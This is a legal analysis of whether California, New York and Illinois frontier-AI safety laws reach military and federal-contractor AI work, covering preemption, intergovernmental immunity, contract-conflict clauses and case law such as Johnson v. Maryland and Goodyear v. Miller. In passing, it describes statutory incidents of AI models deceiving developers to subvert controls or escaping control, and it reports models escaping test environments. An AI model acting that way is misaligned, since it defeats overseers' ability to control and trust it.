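# Federal supremacy and the reach of US state frontier-AI laws over defense work

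## What the state frontier-AI laws require, and the constitutional rules that limit them

California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law imposing safety and transparency duties on the companies that train the most powerful AI models. Some of those companies also work for the US military. Under the Supremacy Clause, in Article VI of the US Constitution, valid federal law prevails over conflicting state law. Courts have read the clause to limit what a state may demand of the federal government and, to a disputed degree, its contractors. How far the three laws apply to defense work therefore depends partly on their wording and partly on the Constitution.

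Suppose a company trains one very large model, sells the public access to it, and adapts a version for the Department of War, as the executive branch has called the Department of Defense since September 2025. The state duties clearly apply to the public product. It is less clear whether the company must also publish a safety report about the military version, or tell a state office when that version injures someone. The laws exempt some federal work, but this section covers the general duties first because they determine how much there is to exempt.

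### Which companies the laws cover

The California Legislature acted first with *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). She signed the amended version, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on July 6, 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), it is the only one of the three laws that requires an annual independent audit.

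The New York and Illinois drafters copied California's core definitions almost word for word. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning (further training that adjusts a finished model). A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained, or started to train, such a model. The heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, which are those that, with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

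These definitions don't depend on who the customer is. A company that trains a qualifying model for a single military buyer becomes a frontier developer when training starts, and its defense revenue counts toward the $500 million threshold.

The state laws differ in geographic reach. The RAISE Act applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York State. A military version of a model built outside New York and run only on a closed network in another state could therefore fall outside the act, without any need for a constitutional argument. California's SB 53 has no such limit, and lawyers read the omission differently. The law firm Cooley points to the presumption, which California courts generally apply, that state law does not operate outside the state. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* leaves open the possibility that SB 53 applies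 to companies based elsewhere. In Illinois, only the duty to file a disclosure statement has an express territorial limit.

### What companies must publish, file and report

The central duty is to write a frontier AI framework, publish it and follow it. The framework is the document in which a large frontier developer explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. All three laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

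- expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- escape from the control of the developer or user.

None of the three laws sets a level of safety that a framework must reach, and none forbids the release of a dangerous model. New York's original act banned deployment that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", but Cooley records that the amendment removed the ban. The laws instead require each company to keep its own promises, and a state attorney general can enforce that duty. This duty affects defense work because the framework must apply to the company's frontier models generally, with no separate category for those it sells to the government.

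Every frontier developer, large or not, must also publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report gives the release date, the intended uses, any general restrictions on use and a few similar facts. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and describe the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

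Under the statute, to "deploy" a model is to make it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. The third party need not be a member of the public, so on an ordinary reading, delivering an adapted model to the Department of War is a deployment and requires a public report. But delivery for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the model does not count, which could exclude many pilot projects. The company's own framework also sets out how it decides whether a change is substantial, which gives the company considerable control over whether a military adaptation triggers a report. If a report is due, the company may redact what is necessary to protect national security or comply with federal law, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keep the full text for five years.

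Large frontier developers must send the state confidential summaries, every three months by default, of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The duty concerns the company's own use, so it would not naturally extend to a version that the military runs for itself.

Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, whatever its revenue. The term covers the following events:

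- unauthorized access to, or theft of or tampering with, a model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces) that results in death or bodily injury;
- actual harm from a catastrophic risk;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls, outside a test designed to elicit them, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

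California gives a company 15 days from discovery to report an incident. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, which can start once the company has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, all three states require the company to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. A company may instead follow a federal reporting rule that the state has designated as equivalent or stricter. New York would still require copies of the federal reports, and Illinois would accept only a federal rule that also requires independent audits.

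This list is narrow. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), AI models have recently escaped testing environments and exploited vulnerabilities on outside platforms in dozens of incidents. Many such events would fall outside the definition if nobody was physically harmed and the damage stayed under $1 billion. On November 18, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations that would expand incident reporting, require independent testing throughout training and deployment, and let California order the emergency shutdown of a model. These recommendations are not law. A shutdown order against a model inside a military system would conflict far more directly with federal authority than any publication duty does.

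New York and Illinois add a filing requirement that California lacks. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state unless it has filed a current disclosure statement naming its owners, offices and contacts, and has paid its share of the cost of administering the law. Only Illinois requires an annual audit. The company must give the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, but it may impose security rules such as review on its own premises. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

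| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act (amended) | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties from January 1, 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; attorney general |
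| Disclosure statement | None | At least every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

### Whistleblowers and penalties

SB 53 and SB 315 protect "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not use a contract to stop these employees from telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or about a breach of the act, and may not punish them for doing so. Large frontier developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. California also requires that, once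 an employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to the retaliation, the company prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure.

SB 53's whistleblower protections cover a small group. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported criticism that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards. An engineer who works on a military version of a model but has no safety role would have to rely on California's general whistleblower statute, which SB 53 leaves intact. New York's amendment deleted that state's special whistleblower section.

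Only the state attorney general can sue for the main civil penalties, and only against large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must publish transparency reports and report incidents, but they don't face these penalties if they fail to do so. New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits for breach of their acts. In California, employees can sue over retaliation, and the court may award attorney's fees.

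### The constitutional limits

The limits go back to *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819). Congress had chartered a national bank, Maryland taxed the notes issued by the bank's Baltimore branch, and the branch's cashier, James McCulloch, refused to pay. The Supreme Court held that Congress could create the bank and that states could not tax its operations. Chief Justice John Marshall reasoned that a state with the power to tax federal institutions could cripple any it disliked.

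Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. Sometimes Congress orders it explicitly. For example, states cannot cap airfares because a 1978 federal statute bars them from regulating airline prices. In other cases the two laws conflict, as when a company cannot obey both or when the state law would obstruct what Congress set out to do. Either way, preemption requires a valid federal law. Cooley observed in March 2026 that states were acting in the absence of federal legislation on frontier models. A June 2026 House discussion draft would suspend state laws on AI development for three years if Congress passed it (Mondaq, 2026). Without such a statute, a defense company that claims preemption has to rely on narrower federal law, such as the rules on classified information or military procurement.

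Intergovernmental immunity can defeat a state law even where Congress has passed nothing on the subject. One part of the doctrine bars states from regulating the federal government directly. In *Johnson v. Maryland* (1920), the Supreme Court threw out the conviction of a Post Office employee who had driven a government mail truck without a state driver's license, because Maryland could not make its permission a condition of delivering the federal mail. The disclosure statements that New York and Illinois require are somewhat similar, since a large frontier developer may not operate without one. Neither state could demand a statement from a federal agency, but it is much less settled whether they could demand one from a private company acting for the agency.

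The other part bans discrimination against the federal government or those who deal with it. In 1989, the Supreme Court ruled against Michigan for taxing the pensions of retired federal employees while exempting those of its own retirees. A neutral law is easier to defend, even when it raises the prices the government pays its suppliers. The state AI laws apply to companies based on computing power and revenue and don't mention federal work as a reason for heavier treatment, so a discrimination claim would have little support in their text.

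The contractor defenses protect private companies from liability for doing what the government told them to do. In *Yearsley v. W.A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940), a landowner sued a builder whose federal river works had washed away part of his land. The Supreme Court held that the builder was not liable because Congress had validly authorized the project and the builder had stayed within its instructions. *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988) extended similar protection to makers of military equipment whose design injures someone. The maker must show that the government approved reasonably precise specifications, that the equipment met them, and that the maker warned the government of dangers it knew about and the government did not.

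These defenses developed in lawsuits over injury and damage, so they fit awkwardly with the state AI laws, which mostly penalize a failure to publish, file or report. A company could argue that a contract forbade it to publish. It would have more trouble showing that the government had directed it to ignore its own safety framework, unless the contract specified something the framework prohibits.

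### Four kinds of actor

How strong these limits are depends heavily on who is doing the work.

A federal agency that trains its own model has the strongest position because the constitutional ban on direct state regulation protects it outright. New York and Illinois also limit the "person" who can be a developer to a nongovernmental body, so their laws do not cover the agency. California's law leaves "person" undefined, so the agency relies more on the constitutional rule there.

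Some contractors run federal laboratories. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, for example, belongs to the Department of Energy, but a private company manages it and employs its staff. That company is a "person" in the ordinary sense, yet it carries out a federal mission at a federal site, largely with federal equipment and money. A state rule about how it trains models comes close to regulating how the government runs its laboratory.

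A company that works only for defense has one customer, but it has its own premises and staff and bears its own commercial risk. Its size may affect its duties more than its constitutional arguments do. Few specialist military suppliers are likely to use 10^26 operations to train their own model, though Cooley advises firms that modify another company's frontier model to check whether the laws cover them. A covered company with revenue of $500 million or less owes only the lighter duties.

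The commercial AI company that also sells to defense, as in the opening example, is the most important of the four in practice. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, all of which also sell AI models to the public. A state can regulate such a company through its public business without touching a military contract, because the rules on frameworks, incident reports and whistleblowers apply to the company as a developer. Any immunity it has would have to cover the military version of a model but not the rest, even though both may come from the same training run.

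## What the state laws say about federal activity and federal contracts

All three state laws release some federal work from their requirements, so a company can sometimes determine its duties for a military model without a constitutional argument. California's SB 53 goes furthest. Its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out risk from lawful federal activity. Section 5(d) makes the act inapplicable where it "strictly conflicts" with a federal contract, and section 5(e) does the same where federal law preempts it. New York and Illinois have the federal-activity exclusion but neither of the section 5 clauses. None of the three laws exempts a company or a model just because the military is a customer.

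### The federal-activity exclusion

Under SB 53, a foreseeable and material risk from "lawful activity of the federal government" is not a catastrophic risk. The California Legislature put this exclusion in the definition of catastrophic risk, so it exempts risks based on their source, whichever company is involved. For example, a company does not have to treat as catastrophic the risk that the Department of War will lawfully use its model in a cyber operation that destroys over $1 billion of an adversary's property. The exclusion does not cover the risk that criminals could steal the same model from the company's servers and use it to build a biological weapon, because that risk comes from the company's storage of the model.

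A contractor could argue that training a model to fill a military order is itself federal activity, but the text gives this wider reading little support. Section 5(d) deals separately with contracts between a federal entity and a developer, and it would add much less if the exclusion already covered whatever a developer did under such a contract. New York and Illinois have no contract clause, but their definitions also support the narrower reading. Both states limit developers to nongovernmental bodies, so the exclusion cannot be there to protect agencies that train their own models. Its main use must be to relieve private developers of assessing what the government lawfully does with their models. A private company that manages a federal laboratory has a stronger claim than an ordinary supplier to be doing the government's own work.

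The exclusion is less clear when a model malfunctions during a lawful operation. If a military system escapes its operators' control and kills 60 civilians, the risk could be attributed to the operation, which was lawful, or to the model's failure, which was nobody's activity. The definition lists escape from the control of a "user" as an incident, and the user may be the military. If the risk comes from the operation, the exclusion removes it for every lawful military use, but if it comes from the failure, the exclusion removes only the harm that the government meant to cause or accepted. Section 5(b) requires courts to construe the act liberally to carry out its purposes, which favors the narrower exclusion.

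The word "lawful" probably makes little difference in practice. A company assesses risk before an operation, often without knowing what the operation will be, and will usually presume that the government intends to act lawfully. An attorney general who disagreed would have to ask a court to rule on the legality of a military operation in a case about a company's compliance paperwork.

### How the exclusion affects each duty in SB 53

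Because the exclusion changes a definition, it reduces only the duties that depend on the term "catastrophic risk".

| Duty in SB 53 | Depends on "catastrophic risk"? | What the company still owes |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a frontier AI framework | Yes | A framework covering risks from every other source |
| Basic items of a transparency report | No | All of them |
| Summaries of risk assessments in that report | Yes | Summaries covering risks from other sources |
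| Summaries of risk from the company's internal use | Yes | Nearly everything, since the company's own use is rarely federal activity |
| Report theft or alteration of weights that causes death or injury | No | The report |
| Report loss of control that causes death or injury | No | The report |
| Report harm from a catastrophic risk | Yes | A report only if the harm has another source |
| Report a model's deception of its developer | Yes | A report if the deception increases risk from another source |
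| Avoid false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Accuracy about the risks that remain |
| Protect whistleblowers | Partly | Protection for reports of breaches and of remaining risks |

The exclusion removes little from most frameworks. A framework must set thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and a model's capabilities do not depend on who buys it. A model that could help someone make a nerve agent poses that risk whatever the military does with it, because it could be stolen or misused by private customers. A company that trained a model for a single military buyer could leave out more, but it would still have to address theft, misuse by its own staff and the model escaping during training.

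A company can also promise more than the statute requires. If its framework covers every model it builds and does not mention the exclusion for federal activity, the attorney general probably could not penalize a lapse that concerned only risk from that activity, because SB 53 defines a framework as protocols for managing catastrophic risk. But all three laws also forbid a large frontier developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance with its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A company that announced that all its models undergo the same tests and then skipped them for a military version could breach that ban, even if it could have openly excluded the federal risks.

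Two kinds of critical safety incident do not depend on the term: unauthorized access to or alteration of a model's weights, and loss of control of a model, when either causes death or injury. Neither has a 50-victim threshold or an exception for federal activity. If a frontier model steering a military drone stopped responding to its operators and injured one technician, the developer would have to report the incident to the state, at least under the statute's text.

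The duty still has limits. Changes that the military is authorized to make to the weights are not "unauthorized", and a weapon that works as intended involves no "loss of control", although the statute doesn't define that term. If the Department of War doesn't tell the developer about an accident, the developer may have nothing to report.

The basic items of a transparency report, such as the release date and intended uses, do not depend on risk either, so the exclusion does not affect them.

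For whistleblowers, SB 53 uses separate definitions in the Labor Code. They cover foundation models generally, not only those above the 10^26 threshold, and count the theft of model weights as a critical safety incident if it damages property. An employee who handles the risk of such incidents is therefore a "covered employee" even if much of the work concerns federal projects. The exclusion narrows only one of the two grounds for a protected disclosure. An employee who fears that a lawful military operation will kill many people cannot call that a catastrophic risk, but can still report that the company failed to file a required incident report.

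### The contract-conflict clause

Section 5(d) of SB 53 lifts the act's requirements "to the extent" that the act "strictly conflicts" with a contract that a frontier developer has signed with a federal body. The clause covers both civilian and military agencies and does not distinguish between contracts signed before and after the act. Section 5 has the same legal force as the act's duties but is not in the codes that contain them, so a reader who looks up only the codified text will miss it. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy in an archive of AI legislation, includes it.

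The words "to the extent" make the exemption partial. If a contract forbids a company from publishing anything about a military model, the duty to publish may not apply to that model. The company must still report incidents confidentially to the state unless the contract forbids that too, and its duties for its public models do not change.

SB 53 does not define "strictly conflicts". It most naturally means that the company cannot obey both the contract and the act, which is the narrower of the two kinds of conflict that courts recognize in preemption cases. A contract that only made compliance slower or more expensive would not qualify, nor would one that didn't mention what the act requires. A term that allows disclosure only with the agency's consent is a closer case, because arguably no strict conflict exists until the company asks and the agency refuses. The company's right to redact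 also removes some conflicts, because a redacted report may satisfy both the contract and the act.

The exemption therefore depends largely on how the contract is drafted, which the agency and the company control. An agency can free a developer from a particular duty by writing a term that contradicts it, including one that requires fewer safeguards than the developer's framework promises. The clause does not require the company to tell the state that it is relying on the exemption, so the California attorney general could easily remain unaware that a company had treated a contract as overriding the act. By contrast, a company must normally describe and justify its redactions, and must declare in advance if it intends to follow a designated federal reporting rule.

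The clause applies only to contracts between a federal entity and a frontier developer, but the military can also buy AI models indirectly. A developer may license its model to a defense company that builds it into a larger system for the Department of War, or sell access through a cloud provider that resells it to agencies. In both cases the developer's contract is with another private company, even if it repeats terms that the agency imposed. A developer might also sign through a subsidiary that handles government sales. SB 53 groups a developer with its affiliates only to measure revenue, so a subsidiary that has trained no model may not be a "frontier developer".

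A developer in this position could argue that a term passed down from an agency serves the same federal interest as one the agency signed directly. The wording of the clause is against this argument, and the rule of liberal construction doesn't help because the act's main purpose is transparency. The developer may still have a preemption argument if federal law itself requires the term. The agency could avoid the problem by contracting with the developer directly.

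Section 5(d) withdraws "this act", including its rule against contracts that silence covered employees. If a developer's contract with an agency barred those employees from reporting a catastrophic risk to the attorney general, the bar would appear to prevail. Section 5(d) would not displace California's older general whistleblower statute, which is not part of the act. It also would not cover an employee's own secrecy agreement with the government, because the developer is not a party to that agreement.

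### Section 5(e) and the meaning of "person"

Section 5(e) adds little, because the Supremacy Clause would displace a preempted state duty even without it. It mainly confirms, along with the severability clause in section 5(a), that the rest of the act should survive if a court finds one application invalid. The section doesn't mention intergovernmental immunity, but a court would apply that doctrine anyway because it comes from the Constitution.

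Because SB 53 does not define "person", it also leaves open whether a federal agency could be a frontier developer. In *Wells v. One2One Learning Foundation* (2006), the California Supreme Court said that general words in a statute exclude government bodies only if including them would infringe sovereign powers. It held that plaintiffs could sue charter school operators as "persons" under the state's False Claims Act, but not public school districts. Although the case concerned California's own public bodies, it is fairly safe to infer from its reasoning that SB 53 excludes federal agencies, because a state duty governing how the military trains a model would plainly interfere with sovereign functions.

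The rest of SB 53 supports the same conclusion. Section 5(d) treats a "federal government entity" and a "frontier developer" as opposite parties to a contract, and the test for a large developer is annual gross revenue, which suits businesses better than agencies. *Wells* is less helpful to contractors. Its treatment of charter schools suggests that a private organization remains a "person" in California even when it performs a public function, so the companies that manage federal laboratories would need an argument from federal law.

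### New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois all exclude lawful federal activity from their definitions of catastrophic risk, though the provisions around those definitions differ. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes Illinois's exclusions as the same as those in the California and New York laws, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three definitions "virtually identical". The law firm Wiley's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), also lists lawful federal activity among New York's exclusions.

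| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act (amended) | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal-activity exclusion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Contract-conflict clause | Yes | No | No |
| Clause yielding to federal preemption | Yes | No | No |
| "Person" limited to nongovernmental bodies | No definition | Yes | Yes |
| Exempt institutions | None | Universities doing academic AI research; the Empire AI consortium and institute | None |
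| Duties that a designated federal rule can satisfy | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | Potentially wider, to the extent the federal rule matches the act |

The missing preemption clause changes nothing of substance, but without a contract clause, a company whose federal contract contradicts a New York or Illinois duty has no exemption to cite and must rely on preemption or immunity. New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S8828* (2026) has a section of exceptions that does not include federal contractors, which makes it hard to argue that the legislature meant to exempt them without saying so.

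The gap also weakens California's exemption for any company that the other laws cover. If New York requires a company to report publicly on a military model developed partly in the state, the company gains little from California's permission to withhold the same information.

Illinois differs slightly in that its General Assembly added delivery primarily for researching a model to the kinds of delivery that do not count as deployment. A military agency that receives a model mainly for research would therefore have a clearer basis in Illinois for saying that no deployment has occurred and no transparency report is due.

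Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that Illinois officials must designate federal rules that a company may follow instead of some state duties, whereas California and New York only permit their officials to do so. In all three states, the designated text must be a federal law, regulation or guidance document. A contract term requiring a developer to report accidents to the Pentagon would therefore not qualify by itself. A Department of War regulation might qualify if its standards were strict enough, and breaking it would then also violate the state act.

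New York's new office has general power to make rules under the RAISE Act, so it could explain how the duties apply to a model the military uses, but it could not change the statutory exclusion. California's law provides for yearly recommendations on updating the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The definition of catastrophic risk, which contains the exclusion, is not on that list, so any change to the exclusion would have to start elsewhere.

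Illinois's SB 315 began in January 2025 as a technical change to a lending law, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)*. The Illinois General Assembly included the federal-activity exclusion in the first Senate amendment that turned it into an AI bill. In February 2026 Senator Bill Cunningham introduced a separate bill with a different approach to federal agreements, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026). It would shield developers from liability for some critical harms if they published safety documents, and would treat a qualifying agreement with a federal agency as meeting that condition. SB 315 has no equivalent provision.

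### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Both section 5 clauses come from SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Senator Scott Wiener, who also authored SB 53, introduced in February 2024. The Assembly passed it 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9 (Bustamante, 2024, *California Governor vetoes AI safety bill*). The governor vetoed it on September 29, 2024 (BillSponsor, *California Senate Bill 1047*).

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) lifted the bill's safety duties where they would "strictly conflict" with a contract between a federal entity and a developer. It also contained the sentence about preemption that became section 5(e). Like SB 53, SB 1047 excluded harm from publicly accessible information and from other software, but it lacked the exclusion for harm from federal activity. It limited "person" to nongovernmental bodies, a definition that SB 53 dropped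 and the other two states adopted.

The contract clause in SB 1047 had more potential conflicts to resolve, because that bill forbade a developer to use a model for most purposes, or release it to the public, if there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning mass casualties or comparably grave damage. A contract that required the developer to use such a model for a military task would have directly contradicted the ban. SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish and report information and to keep their own promises, so strict conflicts should be less common. But its clause covers the whole act, while SB 1047's covered only the section containing the safety duties and did not limit the whistleblower protections.

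SB 53 also omitted a sentence from SB 1047 that limited the exemption. Under that sentence, the safety duties would have applied to any use of a model that was not the subject of a federal contract, even if a federal body had already trained or used the same model. Without it, a company might argue that a federal contract also exempts the commercial version from the same training run. The argument is weak for most duties, because SB 53 gives way only "to the extent" that it conflicts with the contract, and a contract term about the military version seldom conflicts with a duty to report on the public one. The argument is stronger where the contract governs something both versions share, such as the secrecy of a test on the underlying model. A court would then have to decide how far the conflict extends, whereas SB 1047 would have kept the duties in force for the commercial version.

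## Federal agencies, national laboratories and data centers on federal land

No state AI law can regulate a federal agency unless Congress has clearly consented. Lawyers who disagree about defense contractors agree on this. In *Within Bounds*, law professor David S. Rubenstein (2026) argues that states have broad authority over companies that do federal work, but he accepts that they may not directly regulate the government itself. None of the three state laws would bind the Department of War if it trained a frontier model with its own staff on its own computers. The rule is harder to apply to a private company that runs a federal laboratory, or to a commercial AI company that rents space on government land.

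### The ban on regulating agencies directly

*Johnson v. Maryland* (1920) shows what counts as direct regulation. The case concerned a mail-truck driver who lacked a state license, which required an examination and a three-dollar fee. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court that a state could not make federal employees stop work until they had satisfied a state officer of their competence and paid for permission to continue. The Post Office was responsible for choosing competent drivers, and Maryland was adding its own qualifications.

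Holmes did not exempt federal employees from state law altogether. He thought that where federal law did not address the matter, a driver might well have to obey general rules that affected the job only incidentally, such as a rule about turning at street corners.

The next dispute was over Florida's inspection fee on commercial fertilizer. The state required a stamp on every bag to prove payment. The US Department of Agriculture bought fertilizer outside the state and sent it to Florida farmers under a soil conservation program, without inspection or stamps. In September 1942 a Florida official ordered a county association to stop distributing it. The state argued that its fee was reasonable and that the government was only a conduit between manufacturers and farmers.

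In *Mayo v. United States* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected both arguments. The federal government owned the fertilizer, and Florida was demanding a fee before the government could carry out one of its functions. Florida's aim of protecting farmers from fraud did not change the result. The Court distinguished earlier cases in which states had taxed a supplier's purchases or controlled a contractor's milk prices, because those businesses were acting for themselves.

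The U.S. Supreme Court case *Hancock v. Train* (1976) involved a Kentucky law that forbade anyone to operate a source of air pollution without a state permit. In 1972, Kentucky officials asked the Army, the Tennessee Valley Authority (a federal power company) and the Atomic Energy Commission to apply for permits for their sites in the state, including the Paducah Gaseous Diffusion Plant, which enriched uranium. The agencies supplied or offered the information required on the application form but refused to apply for permits.

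Kentucky sued under section 118 of the Clean Air Act, in which Congress told federal facilities to comply with state "requirements respecting control and abatement of air pollution". The U.S. Supreme Court agreed that the facilities had to meet the state's emission limits but held that they did not need state permits. Kentucky had argued that permits were its only way to make facilities produce data and to check that they kept to their schedules. The Court replied that a duty to meet state limits did not imply that the state could enforce them. Congress had to authorize state regulation of federal facilities in clear and unambiguous terms, and section 118 did not mention permits. The Court reached the same result for water permits that day.

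### An agency that trains its own frontier model

New York and Illinois avoid the problem in *Johnson* and *Mayo* because their laws cover only nongovernmental developers. If the RAISE Act covered the Department of Energy, and the department's own employees trained a model with more than 10^26 operations at a site in New York, the required disclosure statement would be like the license in *Johnson*, and the fee like the inspection fee in *Mayo*.

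California's law does not state that limit, but it also requires no filing before training begins. If a California official claimed that SB 53 covered an agency, the state could compare the law's duties to Holmes's example of a rule about turning at street corners. The comparison is weak because a rule about turning applies to every driver and has nothing to do with the mail. A frontier AI framework governs how a developer tests its model and responds to the dangers it finds, and developing the model is this agency's federal task.

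SB 53's focus on disclosure would not help California either. In *Ohio v. Thomas* (1899), the Supreme Court held that Ohio could not punish the head of a federal home for disabled veterans for serving margarine without the small printed sign that state law required. Requiring an agency to publish a report on how it assesses the risks of a military model would interfere with its work considerably more.

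An agency's immunity does not automatically extend to the company that supplied the model. If the Department of War fine-tunes a copy of a company's commercial model, the department's fine-tuning is immune, but the original training was the company's own business activity. Ownership mattered in *Mayo*, where the Court noted that states could inspect fertilizer that the government did not own. AI companies usually license their models and keep ownership of the weights, so a developer would often struggle to claim that its model was government property. Whether the contract gives the company some immunity of its own is a separate dispute.

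### How Congress can consent

Congress can waive the federal government's immunity, and it has done so most fully in environmental law. A few months after *Hancock*, it passed the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act of 1976, which regulates hazardous waste. The act makes federal facilities comply with state and local requirements "both substantive and procedural", to the same extent as anyone else. That wording covers permit requirements like those Kentucky could not enforce in *Hancock*. In 1977 Congress amended the federal air and water pollution laws similarly.

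All these statutes let the President exempt a federal facility for up to a year at a time if the exemption is in the "paramount interest of the United States". The best-known exemption covers the Air Force's classified site near Groom Lake, Nevada, commonly called Area 51.

Former workers at the site and the widow of another sued the Air Force, alleging that it had stored, burned and transported hazardous waste illegally. They also sued the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for failing to inspect the site and publish the results. The Air Force withheld almost all the evidence they requested, citing the state secrets privilege, which allows the government to keep military secrets from a court. The trial judge ruled for the Air Force because the workers could not prove their claims without that evidence.

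The case against the EPA went differently at first. After the workers sued, the agency inspected the site and showed its report to Nevada officials with the right security clearances, but refused to publish it. The judge found no exception for classified information in the waste statute. He ruled that the EPA had to publish the report unless the President granted an exemption, and gave the agency time to obtain one.

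President Bill Clinton signed the exemption on September 29, 1995. The Federal Register's *Presidential Determination on Classified Information Concerning the Air Force's Operating Location* (1995) exempted the site only from federal, state or local waste rules that would require disclosing classified information to unauthorized people. The exemption lasted a year, but Presidents could renew it, and the White House (2003) was still doing so eight years later.

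In *Kasza v. Browner* (1998), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld most of the trial judge's rulings. It rejected the workers' argument that Congress had replaced the state secrets privilege for hazardous waste by creating a presidential exemption. The exemption releases a facility from a regulatory duty, while the privilege keeps evidence out of a lawsuit, so the government may need either or both. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *High court won't review state secrets privilege Area 51 case*.

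Presidents still use these powers. The White House's *Presidential Determination Concerning the Air Force’s Jet Fighter Training Operations* exempts training flights in Idaho, Oregon and Nevada from most federal and state water-pollution rules for a year from April 20, 2026. A lawsuit over the flights was already under way. This exemption is much broader than the one for Groom Lake, which lifted only the duty to disclose secrets.

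Congress has passed no comparable statute for AI, and its consent to state waste or pollution rules does not cover model safety. If it did subject agencies to state AI laws, it would probably give the President a similar power to exempt them. The Groom Lake inspection also offers a partial template for incident reports, because a state official with a clearance can receive a report that the public cannot.

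### Laboratories that contractors run

The Department of Energy owned the Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant in Ohio, and a private company, Goodyear Atomic Corporation, ran it. According to the Department of Justice, the plant used classified technology and full access required a security clearance. It was the only American plant that made fuel for the Navy's nuclear ships.

On July 30, 1980, a maintenance mechanic named Esto Miller fell from a scaffold there and broke his ankle, apparently because his glove caught on a protruding bolt. He received about $9,000 in workers' compensation. Ohio also paid injured workers an extra 15% to 50% if the employer had broken a specific state safety rule, and recovered the money through the employer's insurance premiums. One such rule banned projecting parts on scaffolds, so Miller applied for the extra award.

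Ohio's Industrial Commission refused, saying that state safety codes did not apply to the plant. The Ohio Supreme Court sided with Miller, reasoning that Congress had regulated radiation hazards at nuclear plants without displacing state rules on ordinary hazards such as scaffolds.

In *Goodyear Atomic Corp. v. Miller* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld that result six to two, but for a different reason. Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote that the Ohio judges had wrongly applied the test for private plants, which is whether Congress has displaced state law, when the test for a federal plant is whether Congress has clearly allowed state law to apply. A federally owned facility that performs a federal function keeps its protection from direct state regulation even when a private contractor runs it. Marshall relied on *Hancock*, since the Paducah plant in that case also had a private operator,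 Union Carbide.

Goodyear still lost because Congress had consented. A 1936 statute lets states apply their workers' compensation laws on federal property as they do elsewhere, and several states, including Ohio, already paid extra awards of this kind when Congress passed the statute. The Court therefore did not decide whether the award was direct regulation. It observed that Goodyear could ignore Ohio's safety rules and pay the higher premiums, and that this interfered less than an order to comply would.

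Justice Byron White, joined in dissent by Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, thought the award was in effect a fine, even though the sum at stake was at most $4,429, and did not believe Congress had meant to expose federal plants to such a penalty. But he agreed with the majority that the contractor-run plant counted as part of the federal government for this purpose, so all eight Justices who took part accepted that point.

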